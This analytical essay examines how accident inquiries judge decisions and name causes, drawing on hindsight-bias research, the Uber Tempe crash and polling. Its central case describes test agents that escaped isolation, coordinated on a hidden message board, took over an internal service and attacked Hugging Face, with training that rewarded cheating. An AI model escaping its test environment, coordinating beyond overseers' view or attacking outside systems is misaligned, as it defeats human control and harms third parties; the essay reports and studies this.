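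A near miss like the July break-in can lead readers to two opposite mistakes. One reader may reason that because the break-in happened, it must have looked likely beforehand, so the developer must have known and gone ahead anyway. Another may conclude from the limited damage that testing with lowered safeguards was a reasonable risk. The second reader may be right about the tests, but the mild outcome does not establish it, because a fair defence of the decision would have to work equally well if the agents had broken into a hospital.

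Excusing a lucky decision may do more harm in the long run than condemning an unlucky one. In the file trial, 19 out of 20 companies that skip the backups have no problems. Hardly anyone investigates a trial in which nothing went wrong, and each of these companies can then cite its clean record as a reason to skip the backups again.

A person's role in an event also affects how foreseeable they say it was. Roese and Vohs report that after a failure, people who felt in control tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen, which makes them look perceptive. The reactions to the July break-in roughly fit this pattern, since the company expressed surprise and commentators did not. This does not prove that either side was wrong about what it had expected, and commentators who published a warning before July can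 cite it as evidence.

### When the outcome is evidence about the decision

Some critics think psychologists have been too quick to call all this irrational. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden discusses jurors who have to decide whether a railway company should have foreseen a derailment. Jurors who know that a train did derail rate the danger more highly, and Hedden gives two reasons why they may be right to do so.

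One reason is that the jurors never have all of the company's evidence. An experienced railway worker has seen the track and heard the trains, and no briefing can convey all of that. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so if the train derailed, the company's staff probably had more signs of danger than the briefing includes.

The other reason applies even to someone who has all the evidence, because it can be hard to tell what the evidence supports. Hedden imagines a person who has the data on a chemical and a cancer but has forgotten how to write one formula in the analysis. One version of the formula gives exposed people a 99.9% chance of the disease, and the other gives them 0.1%. If an exposed person then falls ill, the first version is probably right, which would mean the data had supported the higher estimate all along.

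Both arguments are sound, and the file trial shows how strong the first can be. Suppose outsiders know only that the company ran a trial. They believe that 90% of such companies are careful and have a 5% risk of destroying files, while 10% are careless and have a 50% risk. If 1,000 such companies each ran a trial, 45 of the 900 careful ones and 50 of the 100 careless ones would destroy files. After a trial that went wrong, the chance that the company was careless is therefore 50 in 95, or about 53%, up from 10% before the trial. After a trial that went well, the chance falls to between 5% and 6%. Outsiders who know little else about a company are therefore right to become more suspicious of it after an accident.

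The outcome is much less informative once people can see how the company made its decision. If they read the safety team's memo, check the test results behind the 5% estimate and find the work competent, they no longer need to infer the company's competence from the accident. Baron and Hershey likewise accepted that an outcome can reveal something about what the decision maker knew, and that with no other information it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision behind a bad result. To rule out this explanation, they told participants everything relevant that the physician knew, and still found that the outcome biased participants' judgments of the decision.

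The outcome deserves weight in judging a decision when the developer has kept its records private, when it has a motive to misrepresent what it knew, or when experts disagree about what the earlier evidence implied. All three can apply to an AI company. A reader who has seen only OpenAI's account of the June alerts may reasonably count the break-in against the company, but should be ready to drop that inference if the original records support it.

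Even Hedden grants that people may shift further than the evidence warrants, or shift to protect their self-esteem. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends the defence to memory, using the example of someone who gave a claim a 60% chance and later recalls having said 70%. If people remember their old estimates only vaguely, the truth of the claim may be a sensible clue to what they had thought, though they don't need it if they wrote the estimate down.

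Lawyers face the same choice. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, observes that courts and scholars have traditionally focused on keeping outcomes from jurors. It proposes treating the outcome as evidence and deciding in each case how much weight it deserves. There can also be good reasons to punish people or make them pay according to results. Baron and Hershey mention that harsher penalties for worse consequences may set clearer precedents. The company in the file trial may owe its volunteers compensation for their lost files even if the trial was sensible.

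### Remedies, in the order to apply them

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which looks back on the 1975 paper and the work that followed, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect and that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work better. An inquiry can attempt such a reconstruction in four steps, each of which makes the next easier.

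Investigators should begin by collecting documents from before the event, such as risk memos, test plans, alert logs and staff messages. Interviews are a poor substitute, because people's memories of what they expected shift towards what happened. The dissertation *I knew it all along* found that hindsight also distorts what people write about an event, and that reading a distorted article can increase the reader's own bias. So investigators should read the documents from before the event before they read newspaper reconstructions, and preferably before the company's report.

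Documents that record the reasons for a decision may also reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others, in which people relied less on outcomes if the researchers first drew attention to the decision makers' intentions. But the company usually holds the documents and can choose which to release, and staff who expect an inquiry may write memos to protect themselves.

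Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". In the *Hindsight bias* part of *Judgment and Decision Making*, he recalls how her book showed people blaming the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise. Investigators can correct for this by using the records to list the alarms that led nowhere. If the company in the file trial received 60 similar alerts in the previous year and 59 of them meant nothing, the investigators should ask how much work would have been lost by stopping for all 60, not just for the one that mattered.

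The list can also show that the company was careless. If there were only three such alerts, or if each took ten minutes to check, ignoring them was careless even if no harm followed. To judge OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June, a reader would want to know how many similar alerts the staff had handled that spring. The case for this step comes from history and logic, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

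Next, the investigators should estimate the probability of harm as of the date of the decision. Fischhoff's students were bad at this, but a later experiment is more encouraging. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first judged the outcome's probability with hindsight, giving an average of 58.85%. When the researchers then asked them for an estimate without hindsight, the average fell to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Some participants may have lowered their estimates only because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. Still, asking for both figures is easy, and it makes people state how much the outcome has influenced them.

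Explaining how things could have turned out differently also helps. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians learned a patient's correct diagnosis and then judged how likely it had seemed from the symptoms. Those who first gave a reason supporting each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

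Appointing experts is not a reliable substitute for these measures. The 1991 review linked expertise to a smaller hindsight bias, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no connection.

The last step is to have one assessor judge the decision without knowing the outcome. This is the most direct remedy, because an outcome cannot bias someone who does not know it, and the experiments use such people as the standard of comparison. The assessor needs a file that stops at the date of the decision, which is why the documents and the list of alarms come first. For a famous incident, the investigators would have to remove names and recognisable details, or find someone who had not followed the news. They could also mix the file with others about decisions that ended well, so that the assessor cannot assume this one ended badly.

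Hedden objects that hiding the outcome may discard useful evidence and make the verdict less accurate. Adding a second assessor who knows the outcome addresses this objection. Suppose that in the file trial the assessor who does not know the outcome puts the risk at 6%, and the one who does puts it at 15%. The second assessor must justify the extra nine percentage points from the case file. If she noticed a failed test that her colleague overlooked, the company should have noticed it too, and the higher figure may be fair. If her only evidence is the destroyed files, the inquiry should use the 6%, but should still ask why the company did not pay for backups.

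## Choosing which causes to name

An inquiry that judges OpenAI's decisions fairly still has to say what caused the break-in, and no document can settle that by itself. Every accident depends on many conditions without which it would not have happened. A forest fire started by lightning also needs dry wood and oxygen, but people say that the lightning caused it and leave out the oxygen. Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for picking one or a few such conditions and calling them the cause.

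John Stuart Mill thought there was no justification for singling out one condition as the cause, because the real cause is all of the conditions together. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, reply that treating every condition alike gives people no guidance about what to do. It may be true that a student who failed a test would not have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher, and also that she would not have failed if she had drunk less the night before. Only the second fact helps her prepare for the next test.

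Two readers can therefore accept the same list of conditions for the July break-in and still name different causes.

### What guides the choice

The legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people name the abnormal condition as the cause, and that what counts as abnormal depends on who is asking. In their example, a man with stomach ulcers gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife, who is used to the ulcers, blames the parsnips. His doctor, who knows that most people can eat parsnips safely, is more likely to name the ulcers.

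Readers of the July incident seem to divide in much the same way. Security engineers assume that a hostile program will attack whatever it can reach, so they see the missing monitors as abnormal and call them the cause. AI safety researchers expect enclosures to have flaws, so for them the cause is that agents taking a test organised a break-in.

Experiments support the idea that people tend to call something a cause when it departs from a norm. In one that Hitchcock and Knobe describe, participants judged a story about a receptionist who keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. She would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one. Yet participants' agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2 on a scale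 from 1 to 7, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

Participants might just have wanted to blame the professor. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe ran a study with 3,422 people, including 327 professional philosophers, using cases in which nobody was to blame. In one, a machine short-circuits because a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, when only the black wire is supposed to. Agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit averaged 4.9, compared with 2.7 for the black wire. In another, a patient recovers thanks to a drug that both a pharmacist and a doctor had to approve. The pharmacist's approval was routine, but the doctor's broke hospital policy, and participants gave the doctor's decision more credit for the recovery. The philosophers' answers followed the same pattern.

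Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because correcting what is abnormal is usually the best way to prevent a repeat. Moving the red wire restores the machine's design, while moving the black one might cause a new fault. But people who disagree about norms will also disagree about causes. The same paper cites an experiment in which supporters and opponents of abortion rights made different causal judgements about acts intended to end a fetus's life.

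The wish to blame someone can also affect which cause people name, with less useful results. In *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), 174 students read about John, who drives at 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone and hits another car at an intersection. Half read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. Each story also included another contributing condition, such as oil on the road or another driver who ignored a stop sign. When asked for the primary cause of the accident, 43 of the 87 students who had read about the present named John, compared with 69 of the 87 who had read about the cocaine.

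John drove at the same speed in both stories, so a road engineer could not use his reason for speeding to make the intersection safer. Hitchcock and Knobe's defence of causal selection does not help here. Having to name a single cause may also have exaggerated the difference between the stories. When the same students rated how far John was a cause, on a scale from 0 to 10, the averages were much closer, at 5.7 in the story with the present and 6.5 in the one with the cocaine.

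Samland and Waldmann describe another possible explanation, that the question is ambiguous. Someone who asks whether a person caused an accident may want to know what that person contributed, or whether that person should be held accountable for it. An inquiry can reduce the confusion by asking witnesses and experts the two questions separately.

Professional investigators also bring a model of how accidents happen. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals and found that all treated accidents as the result of complex but linear chains of causes. It concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the model's assumptions, and that those causes typically become the list of problems to fix. The study covered manuals, so it doesn't measure how often investigators are wrong. But OpenAI's initial treatment of the July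 break-in as a security issue fits the pattern, since a form designed for security incidents has an obvious place to record a missing monitor but may have none for a training run that rewarded cheating.

### Reports that waver between one cause and many

The US National Transportation Safety Board ends its accident reports with a formal finding of probable cause. According to the historian of science Peter Galison in *An Accident of History*, the investigators trace causes outwards into training, suppliers and regulation, but then narrow the explanation to one action or one faulty part.

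In January 1982 an Air Florida jet took off from Washington in snow, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. Ice had blocked a pressure probe in the engines, so the cockpit gauges showed full take-off power when the engines were producing much less. Ice and snow also covered the wings. Investigators found that a de-icing truck had the wrong nozzle, which left 18% glycol in a mixture that should have contained 30%. Galison asks whether we should conclude that the nozzle killed these people, or that the clerk who bought it was responsible. The NTSB held the captain immediately responsible, because he didn't abandon the take-off when his first officer questioned the instruments, and didn't demand full power quickly enough once in the air.

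Simulator tests supported the finding about full power, but they also supported naming other causes. The simulated plane went down with low power and contaminated wings together, but not with either alone. Clean wings would therefore have saved the flight too, so the tests give no reason to rank the captain's errors above those of the people who de-iced the plane.

The NTSB used simulators again after an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart in 1989 and disabled the plane's flight controls. Test pilots could not reliably land the simulated plane, and the board praised the real crew, who had saved 185 of the 296 people aboard. Jim Burnett dissented from the report's account of the cause. He held the engine maker, the aircraft maker and the federal regulator equally responsible, because they could have done more to protect the plane from a disintegrating engine.

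Galison attributes the tendency to name a single cause partly to the groups that contribute to these reports. Manufacturers want to limit their liability, and regulators prefer problems that a rule change can solve. But he also sees a practical advantage in narrow findings, which engineers can act on quickly. Under international guidance since 1994, investigators should list both the immediate causes and the "deeper systemic causes".

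### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed, it could not predict her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent the collision without braking harder than its design allowed. It then delayed its response for a second, as its designers had intended, before sounding an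 alarm and starting a plan to slow the car gradually.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber had set that system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. The last safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

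The NTSB identified the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed several contributing factors at Uber, including poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

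| Condition | Where the NTSB placed it | Evidence about what changing it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted operator | Probable cause | The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact |
| Volvo's braking switched off | Among the findings, but not in the statement of causes | In Volvo's simulation, the car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the rest |
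| Software that made no allowance for jaywalkers | Among the findings, but not in the statement of causes | In Uber's simulation, later software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash |

Both companies had a stake in the results of their own simulations, and Volvo assumed that its sensors would work perfectly. Even so, the evidence that the brakes and the software were causes is at least as good as the evidence that the operator was. Vasquez's conduct stands out because she broke a clear rule. Uber had far fewer rules to break, because Arizona set no special conditions for testing with a person in the car. If people pick out rule violations as causes, weak regulation can make a company's choices look like background conditions instead.

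The NTSB made six recommendations, addressed to the federal road safety agency, Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators and Uber. It did not ask operators to put away their phones. Lundberg and colleagues (2010) found in *What you find is not always what you fix* that investigators' recommendations also depend on factors other than causes. In this case the mismatch between the probable cause and the recommendations was sensible, because a rule for every test car can prevent more crashes than a warning to one operator. But anyone who read only the probable cause would have missed what the NTSB most wanted to change.

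Prosecutors, by contrast, had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. Maricopa County, where Herzberg died, had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019, the Yavapai county attorney wrote to her Maricopa counterpart that she had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). Her office gave no further reasons (Jones Day, 2019), but it recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She eventually pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*).

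The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Yet it named the operator as the probable cause, and she was also the person prosecuted. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over the system's behaviour. Marc Green makes a similar criticism of the NTSB in *Death By Uber 4*. He thinks 72 uneventful trips along the same route were bound to make the operator less vigilant, and finds it inexplicable that the board recognised this problem and still named her as the probable cause.

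Elish's argument explains why blame tends to fall on the operator, but it does not show that Vasquez deserved none. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded to an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and Herzberg had been in clear view for 5.6 seconds. Uber was also at fault, and blaming one does not reduce the fault of the other. The company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had good reason to know that its last safeguard was unreliable.

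### Redesign the system or run it better

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have looked for the cause in the structure of the system. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies it to AI. Perrow called a system complex if its parts can interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled if trouble in one part has large effects on the others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually replace a missing professor. A railway is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought such systems will almost inevitably have a major accident if they run long enough. He recommended abandoning technologies whose risks outweigh their benefits and redesigning the others.

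Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do complex, dangerous work with very few accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and staff who report small errors early. They believed a well-run organisation can avoid most of the accidents that Perrow considered almost inevitable.

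The two schools would give Uber different advice. An adviser who followed Perrow would notice that a safety measure, Volvo's brakes, interfered with the system it was supposed to protect, and that Uber responded by switching the brakes off. This adviser would recommend slower cars, closed tracks or no tests on public roads. An adviser from the other school would let the tests continue but bring back the second operator, review the recordings and set up a safety department.

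Uber did some of both. It limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where it had tested at up to 45 mph, and it restored the second operator. It also worked with Volvo to resolve the conflict between the two systems so the emergency brakes could stay on. The advisers would still disagree about whether good management could ever justify returning to 45 mph. The crash alone cannot settle this, because Perrow's followers can treat any accident as confirmation that accidents are inevitable, while their opponents can find some management failure behind it.

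In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues considered AI systems complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few products connected one model to another. They recommended keeping the coupling loose, for example by requiring a person to confirm an action before the system carries it out. That description is now out of date. The July agents were coordinating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. Perrow's followers would want to separate the agents more strictly and slow them down. Their opponents would ask why news of the agents' message board apparently never reached the leaders who handled the 5 July alert.

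### A prevention test for the Hugging Face incident

Investigators can ask two questions about each cause that someone names, instead of arguing over which condition was the real cause. What change would have prevented this event, and which other events would the same change prevent? The second question follows Hitchcock and Knobe's point that a useful remedy has to work in other cases too. The answers below rely on what OpenAI and the outside investigators had reported by the autumn.

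| Named cause | Change | Would it have prevented the July break-in? | What else might it prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test environment | Stronger isolation | Yes, if the isolation held | Other escapes from tests, whatever the model's aims |
| Missing monitors | Monitors on every test, and staff who will stop it | Probably, if staff acted on the alert | Any misbehaviour slow enough for people to interrupt |
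| Lowered safeguards | Tests with the instructions and software of the public product | Probably | Other accidents during testing, at the cost of knowing less about what models can do |
| Tasks that no model had solved | Removing or replacing them | Possibly | Similar cheating on other tests |
| Training that reinforced cheating | Detecting the cheating and no longer rewarding it | Unknown | Misbehaviour both in tests and in products |
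| No legal duty to build shutdown powers | The bill introduced by Lieu and Moran | Probably not | Incidents that people have noticed but cannot stop |

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have given a warning in time, but a warning helps only if staff act on it, and after the alert of 27 June they saw no need to stop the test. The estimate also comes from an interested party, as did the simulations after the Tempe crash.

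A shutdown law does badly on the first question because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until about a week after they had broken in, so nobody would have known to shut them down before then. Giving defenders open models would not have prevented the break-in either, because the filters on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's staff only when they were analysing it. Open models may still be a good remedy for problems in responding to an attack.

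Isolation would have prevented the July incident, but it offers less protection when customers deliberately give agents access to the internet. Better training could prevent far more incidents, though nobody has shown that it would have stopped the agents in July. Security professionals and AI safety researchers therefore disagree partly because they give different weight to preventing this incident and preventing others, but both remedies can be worth adopting.

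Comparing the OpenAI incident with another one shows how the second question works. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* describes a case where a configuration error exposed real systems to models that Anthropic was testing. The models treated those systems as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, appear to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. Stronger isolation would have prevented both incidents. Training models to respect boundaries would have done little in Anthropic's case, because the models did not recognise that they had crossed one. The two cases support the article's advice that companies should concentrate on what agents can reach and what permissions they hold, but both happened during testing, where isolation helps most.

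### Does the set-up explain the behaviour?

Some critics would remove the model from the list of causes. Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, argued for this in a February 2026 article for the Internet Governance Project. He was responding to a news story about an AI agent that had "bullied" an engineer who had rejected its code. Mueller asked who had created the agent's accounts, what instructions it had received and whether anyone had designed the situation to provoke it. In his reviews of safety experiments, he had found highly specialised instructions and often conflicting objectives. Once researchers disclose these details, he argued, the evidence of autonomy disappears. He proposed renaming the field "software liability research" and studying how AI products cause harm and who should pay for it.

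Mueller wrote five months before the break-in, but later disclosures give his argument some support by showing that the set-up mattered a great deal. The first reports described models that had escaped and attacked another company. By the end of August, readers also knew about the lowered safeguards, the missing monitors and the unsolved tasks, and OpenAI had found that the instructions and software of its public product could make such attacks far rarer.

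A set-up can permit behaviour without fully explaining it. Uber's decision to use one operator made it easier for Vasquez to look at her phone without anyone noticing, but it does not fully explain why she did so. Similarly, OpenAI's set-up gave its agents the opportunity to attack Hugging Face, but no human had directed them to do it. Some agents joined the attack while others declined on ethical grounds, which suggests that the set-up was not the whole explanation.

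Mueller could answer that the agents did not all have the same tasks or read the same messages, and that a language model's output varies partly at random. Both points are true, but training determines how likely each response is. Knowing that a model is unusually likely to choose an attack may help predict what it will do in a different set-up. One can accept this without believing that the model is conscious or has free will.

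Experiments could show how far each side is right. OpenAI measured the effect of the set-up by repeating the test with different instructions and software. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to run differently trained models in the original set-up, under much stronger isolation. If all of them planned similar attacks, Mueller would have good reason to focus on the set-up. If some of them consistently refused, training should also be named as a cause. Neither result would excuse OpenAI, because its staff chose both the set-up and the training.

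## Checking whether a reading comes from the incident or from the reader

Many readers thought the July break-in confirmed what they already believed about AI. Some of them may be right, but others would have found support for their view in almost any incident. It is hard for readers to tell which group they are in, so psychologists have tested people by giving the same account to readers with opposite views.

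In the experiment closest to an AI incident, Plous (1991, *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*) gave supporters and opponents of a technology identical accounts of a breakdown that stopped short of catastrophe. The supporters noticed that the safeguards had worked, while the opponents noticed that the breakdown had happened. Each side felt the account confirmed its view.

Both sides had the facts right. In a contained breakdown, one part of a system fails and another part catches the failure, so each side can find evidence for its view. The same is true of the July break-in. A supporter of OpenAI can point to the limited damage and the quick admission, and an opponent can point to the break-in itself and how late OpenAI noticed it. Both accounts are accurate, but a reader who considers only one misses part of what happened.

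Plous was building on a death penalty experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of capital punishment and half opponents, and showed each of them two made-up studies. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. For some students, the before-and-after study suggested that executions deter murder and the comparison of neighbours suggested that they don't. For the rest, the experimenters swapped the results.

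Students found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, and they criticised the other. The quality of the methods can't explain this, because each method supported deterrence for some students and opposed it for others. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to readily accept evidence that fits one's view and scrutinise evidence that doesn't. After reading the same two studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents more hostile to it, which psychologists call polarization.

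### The wording of a near miss

People can also read a near miss in two ways without having taken a side beforehand. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin showed this in 2012 with decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. Although the hazard was the same, people who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost occurred took more.

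A reader commenting on Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) gave the space shuttle Challenger as an example. On flights before the disaster, a rubber seal had burned partway through. NASA could have concluded from this that it was operating outside safe conditions, but the prevailing reaction was that the mission had been safe because the seal had held.

The alert of 5 July may have affected OpenAI's staff in the same way, since the company resumed testing two days later. Resuming would have seemed natural if they saw the agents' takeover of an internal service as a problem they had caught in time, but they would have had more reason to wait if they saw it as an attack that had nearly got out. This is a guess, but an inquiry could check it by reading how they described the alert to one another.

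The cause people are given for an incident also affects how they react to it. Rosoff, John and Cui (2017), in *Public Response to a Near-Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario*, told 773 people about a nuclear plant that lost coolant but avoided disaster. They varied the cause (a software failure, a cyberattack or an earthquake) and whether a radiation leak remained possible afterwards. People felt worse, saw more risk and were more inclined to stay away when the trouble came from outside, as with an earthquake, than when it came from the plant's own software. Lingering uncertainty about the consequences had the same effect. Two readers who attribute an incident to different causes may therefore feel different amounts of fear, even if they agree about how close it came to disaster.

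### Do people really move apart?

There is good evidence that people judge evidence unevenly, but much weaker evidence that their views end up further apart as a result. Both Plous and the 1979 team relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed, and those reports may be inaccurate. Someone who has just spent ten minutes finding faults in a study that contradicts their view may well feel surer of that view, yet give exactly the same answer as before when asked about the death penalty itself.

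Arthur Miller and colleagues raised this objection in 1993. They compared the attitudes people stated before and after reading the evidence, and did not find the polarization that shows up when people describe how their own attitudes changed.

In 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They assigned evidence to people at random and then measured their opinions. On the whole, people's opinions moved slightly towards the evidence, even among those who had disagreed with it at the start. If backlash, where opinions move away from the evidence, were common, it should have shown up in these experiments.

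Suppose that before the July break-in, one columnist thought there was a 70% chance that developers could keep their agents under control, and another thought 20%. Afterward they say 60% and 15%. Both have learned the same thing from the incident, but they still write columns with opposite conclusions, and a reader who sees only the columns will think the incident drove them apart. To know whether it did, the reader would need their estimates from June.

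The critics' results cast doubt on the claim that each side became more extreme, but they do not rule out the rest of Plous's finding, because people can focus on different parts of the same story without changing their views at all. A contained breakdown also leaves more room for this selective reading than a study with a clear result.

There is no good reason to assume that a technically skilled opponent is more biased than a layperson, though skill doesn't guarantee fairness either. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that people who are good with numbers were more partisan than others when they interpreted figures on gun control, presumably because they were better at finding the reading they wanted. But some attempts to repeat this result have failed.

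### Experiments and polls about AI

The best experiment on AI used a similar test with numbers. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, showed tables of invented results to two samples of German adults (1,692 and 2,464 people). In one table, human clerks had 348 satisfied and 98 dissatisfied applicants for parking permits, while an AI system had 202 and 41. The clerks had more satisfied applicants, but the AI had a higher satisfaction rate, at 83% against 78%. Other participants saw the numbers swapped between the clerks and the AI, and others saw them under the neutral labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

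People's attitudes to AI had a large effect on whether they chose the right answer with the real labels, but no effect with neutral ones. With the real labels, people whose attitudes fitted the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, and people whose attitudes clashed with it were more than 20 points less likely. The pattern was similar for the safety of self-driving cars. When the AI system predicted whether prisoners would reoffend, attitudes mattered only if the correct answer was unwelcome. People's views on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had a much less consistent effect, so general feelings about AI seem to have mattered more than policy positions.

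Some of this may be guesswork rather than motivated reasoning. In the parking study, people chose the right one of two possible answers just 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who cannot work out a table and falls back on a general opinion of AI has not twisted the evidence, but their answer is still a poor guide to what the table shows. An incident report is harder to interpret than four numbers, so readers probably fall back on their opinions there too.

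The effect of the events of 2026 on public opinion is much less clear. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a good baseline, because its survey of 1,320 American adults ran from 16 June to 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI's admission. At the end of July, Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' views of AI had worsened after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. But Gallup published its findings only about a week after OpenAI's admission, so part of the change probably began before the incident.

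Polls in the autumn found that the public was worried about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In another pollster's October survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

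None of these figures isolates the effect of the July break-in. The pollsters asked different questions, and *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five surveys, shows that the wording matters. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% of people took it, which left 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so the pessimism is real, but it has several possible sources. A computer scientist at Quinnipiac noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. No human directed the break-in, so it is mainly evidence about the threat from AI itself, which worries Americans less.

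The most direct evidence that the incident changed minds comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to register their reactions to messages about AI risk. The July script backed its warnings of catastrophe with quotations from people who run AI companies, such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the researchers replaced the quotations with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard, and both groups began to find the catastrophic risks plausible.

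This fits Guess and Coppock's results better than it fits polarization, since people with different politics moved in the same direction. But it is weak evidence about the public. The firm was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules, so its participants heard an advocate's version of the incident. The firm does not state how many people took part, and no comparison group heard the new script without the story. Between rounds, the researchers also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the August groups more receptive.

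The break-in made a grave risk believable to participants in the July groups, but it was not why they wanted regulation. They had supported the six policies on offer whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### How nuclear experts disowned Fukushima

There is a longer record of how people react to nuclear accidents than to AI incidents. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. About a month later, Jones, Elgueta and Eiser (2015), in *Reconciling nuclear risk*, asked 140 people at the University of Sheffield to design a British electricity supply from coal, gas, nuclear power, renewables and imports. The participants included about as much nuclear power as a different group had a year before the accident. Supporters kept their view by stressing that Britain needed nuclear power. Because the two groups were different people, recruited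 differently, the comparison can't show that no individual changed their mind. But national polls also found only a modest and temporary dip in support.

Similar things had happened after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Among people who lived near a British nuclear power station, attitudes became slightly more negative. Those who favoured nuclear power were less likely to regard Chernobyl as a catastrophe. Some supporters argued that such accidents were rare. Others thought a Soviet accident had little relevance to Britain, or expected it to make the industry safer in the long run.

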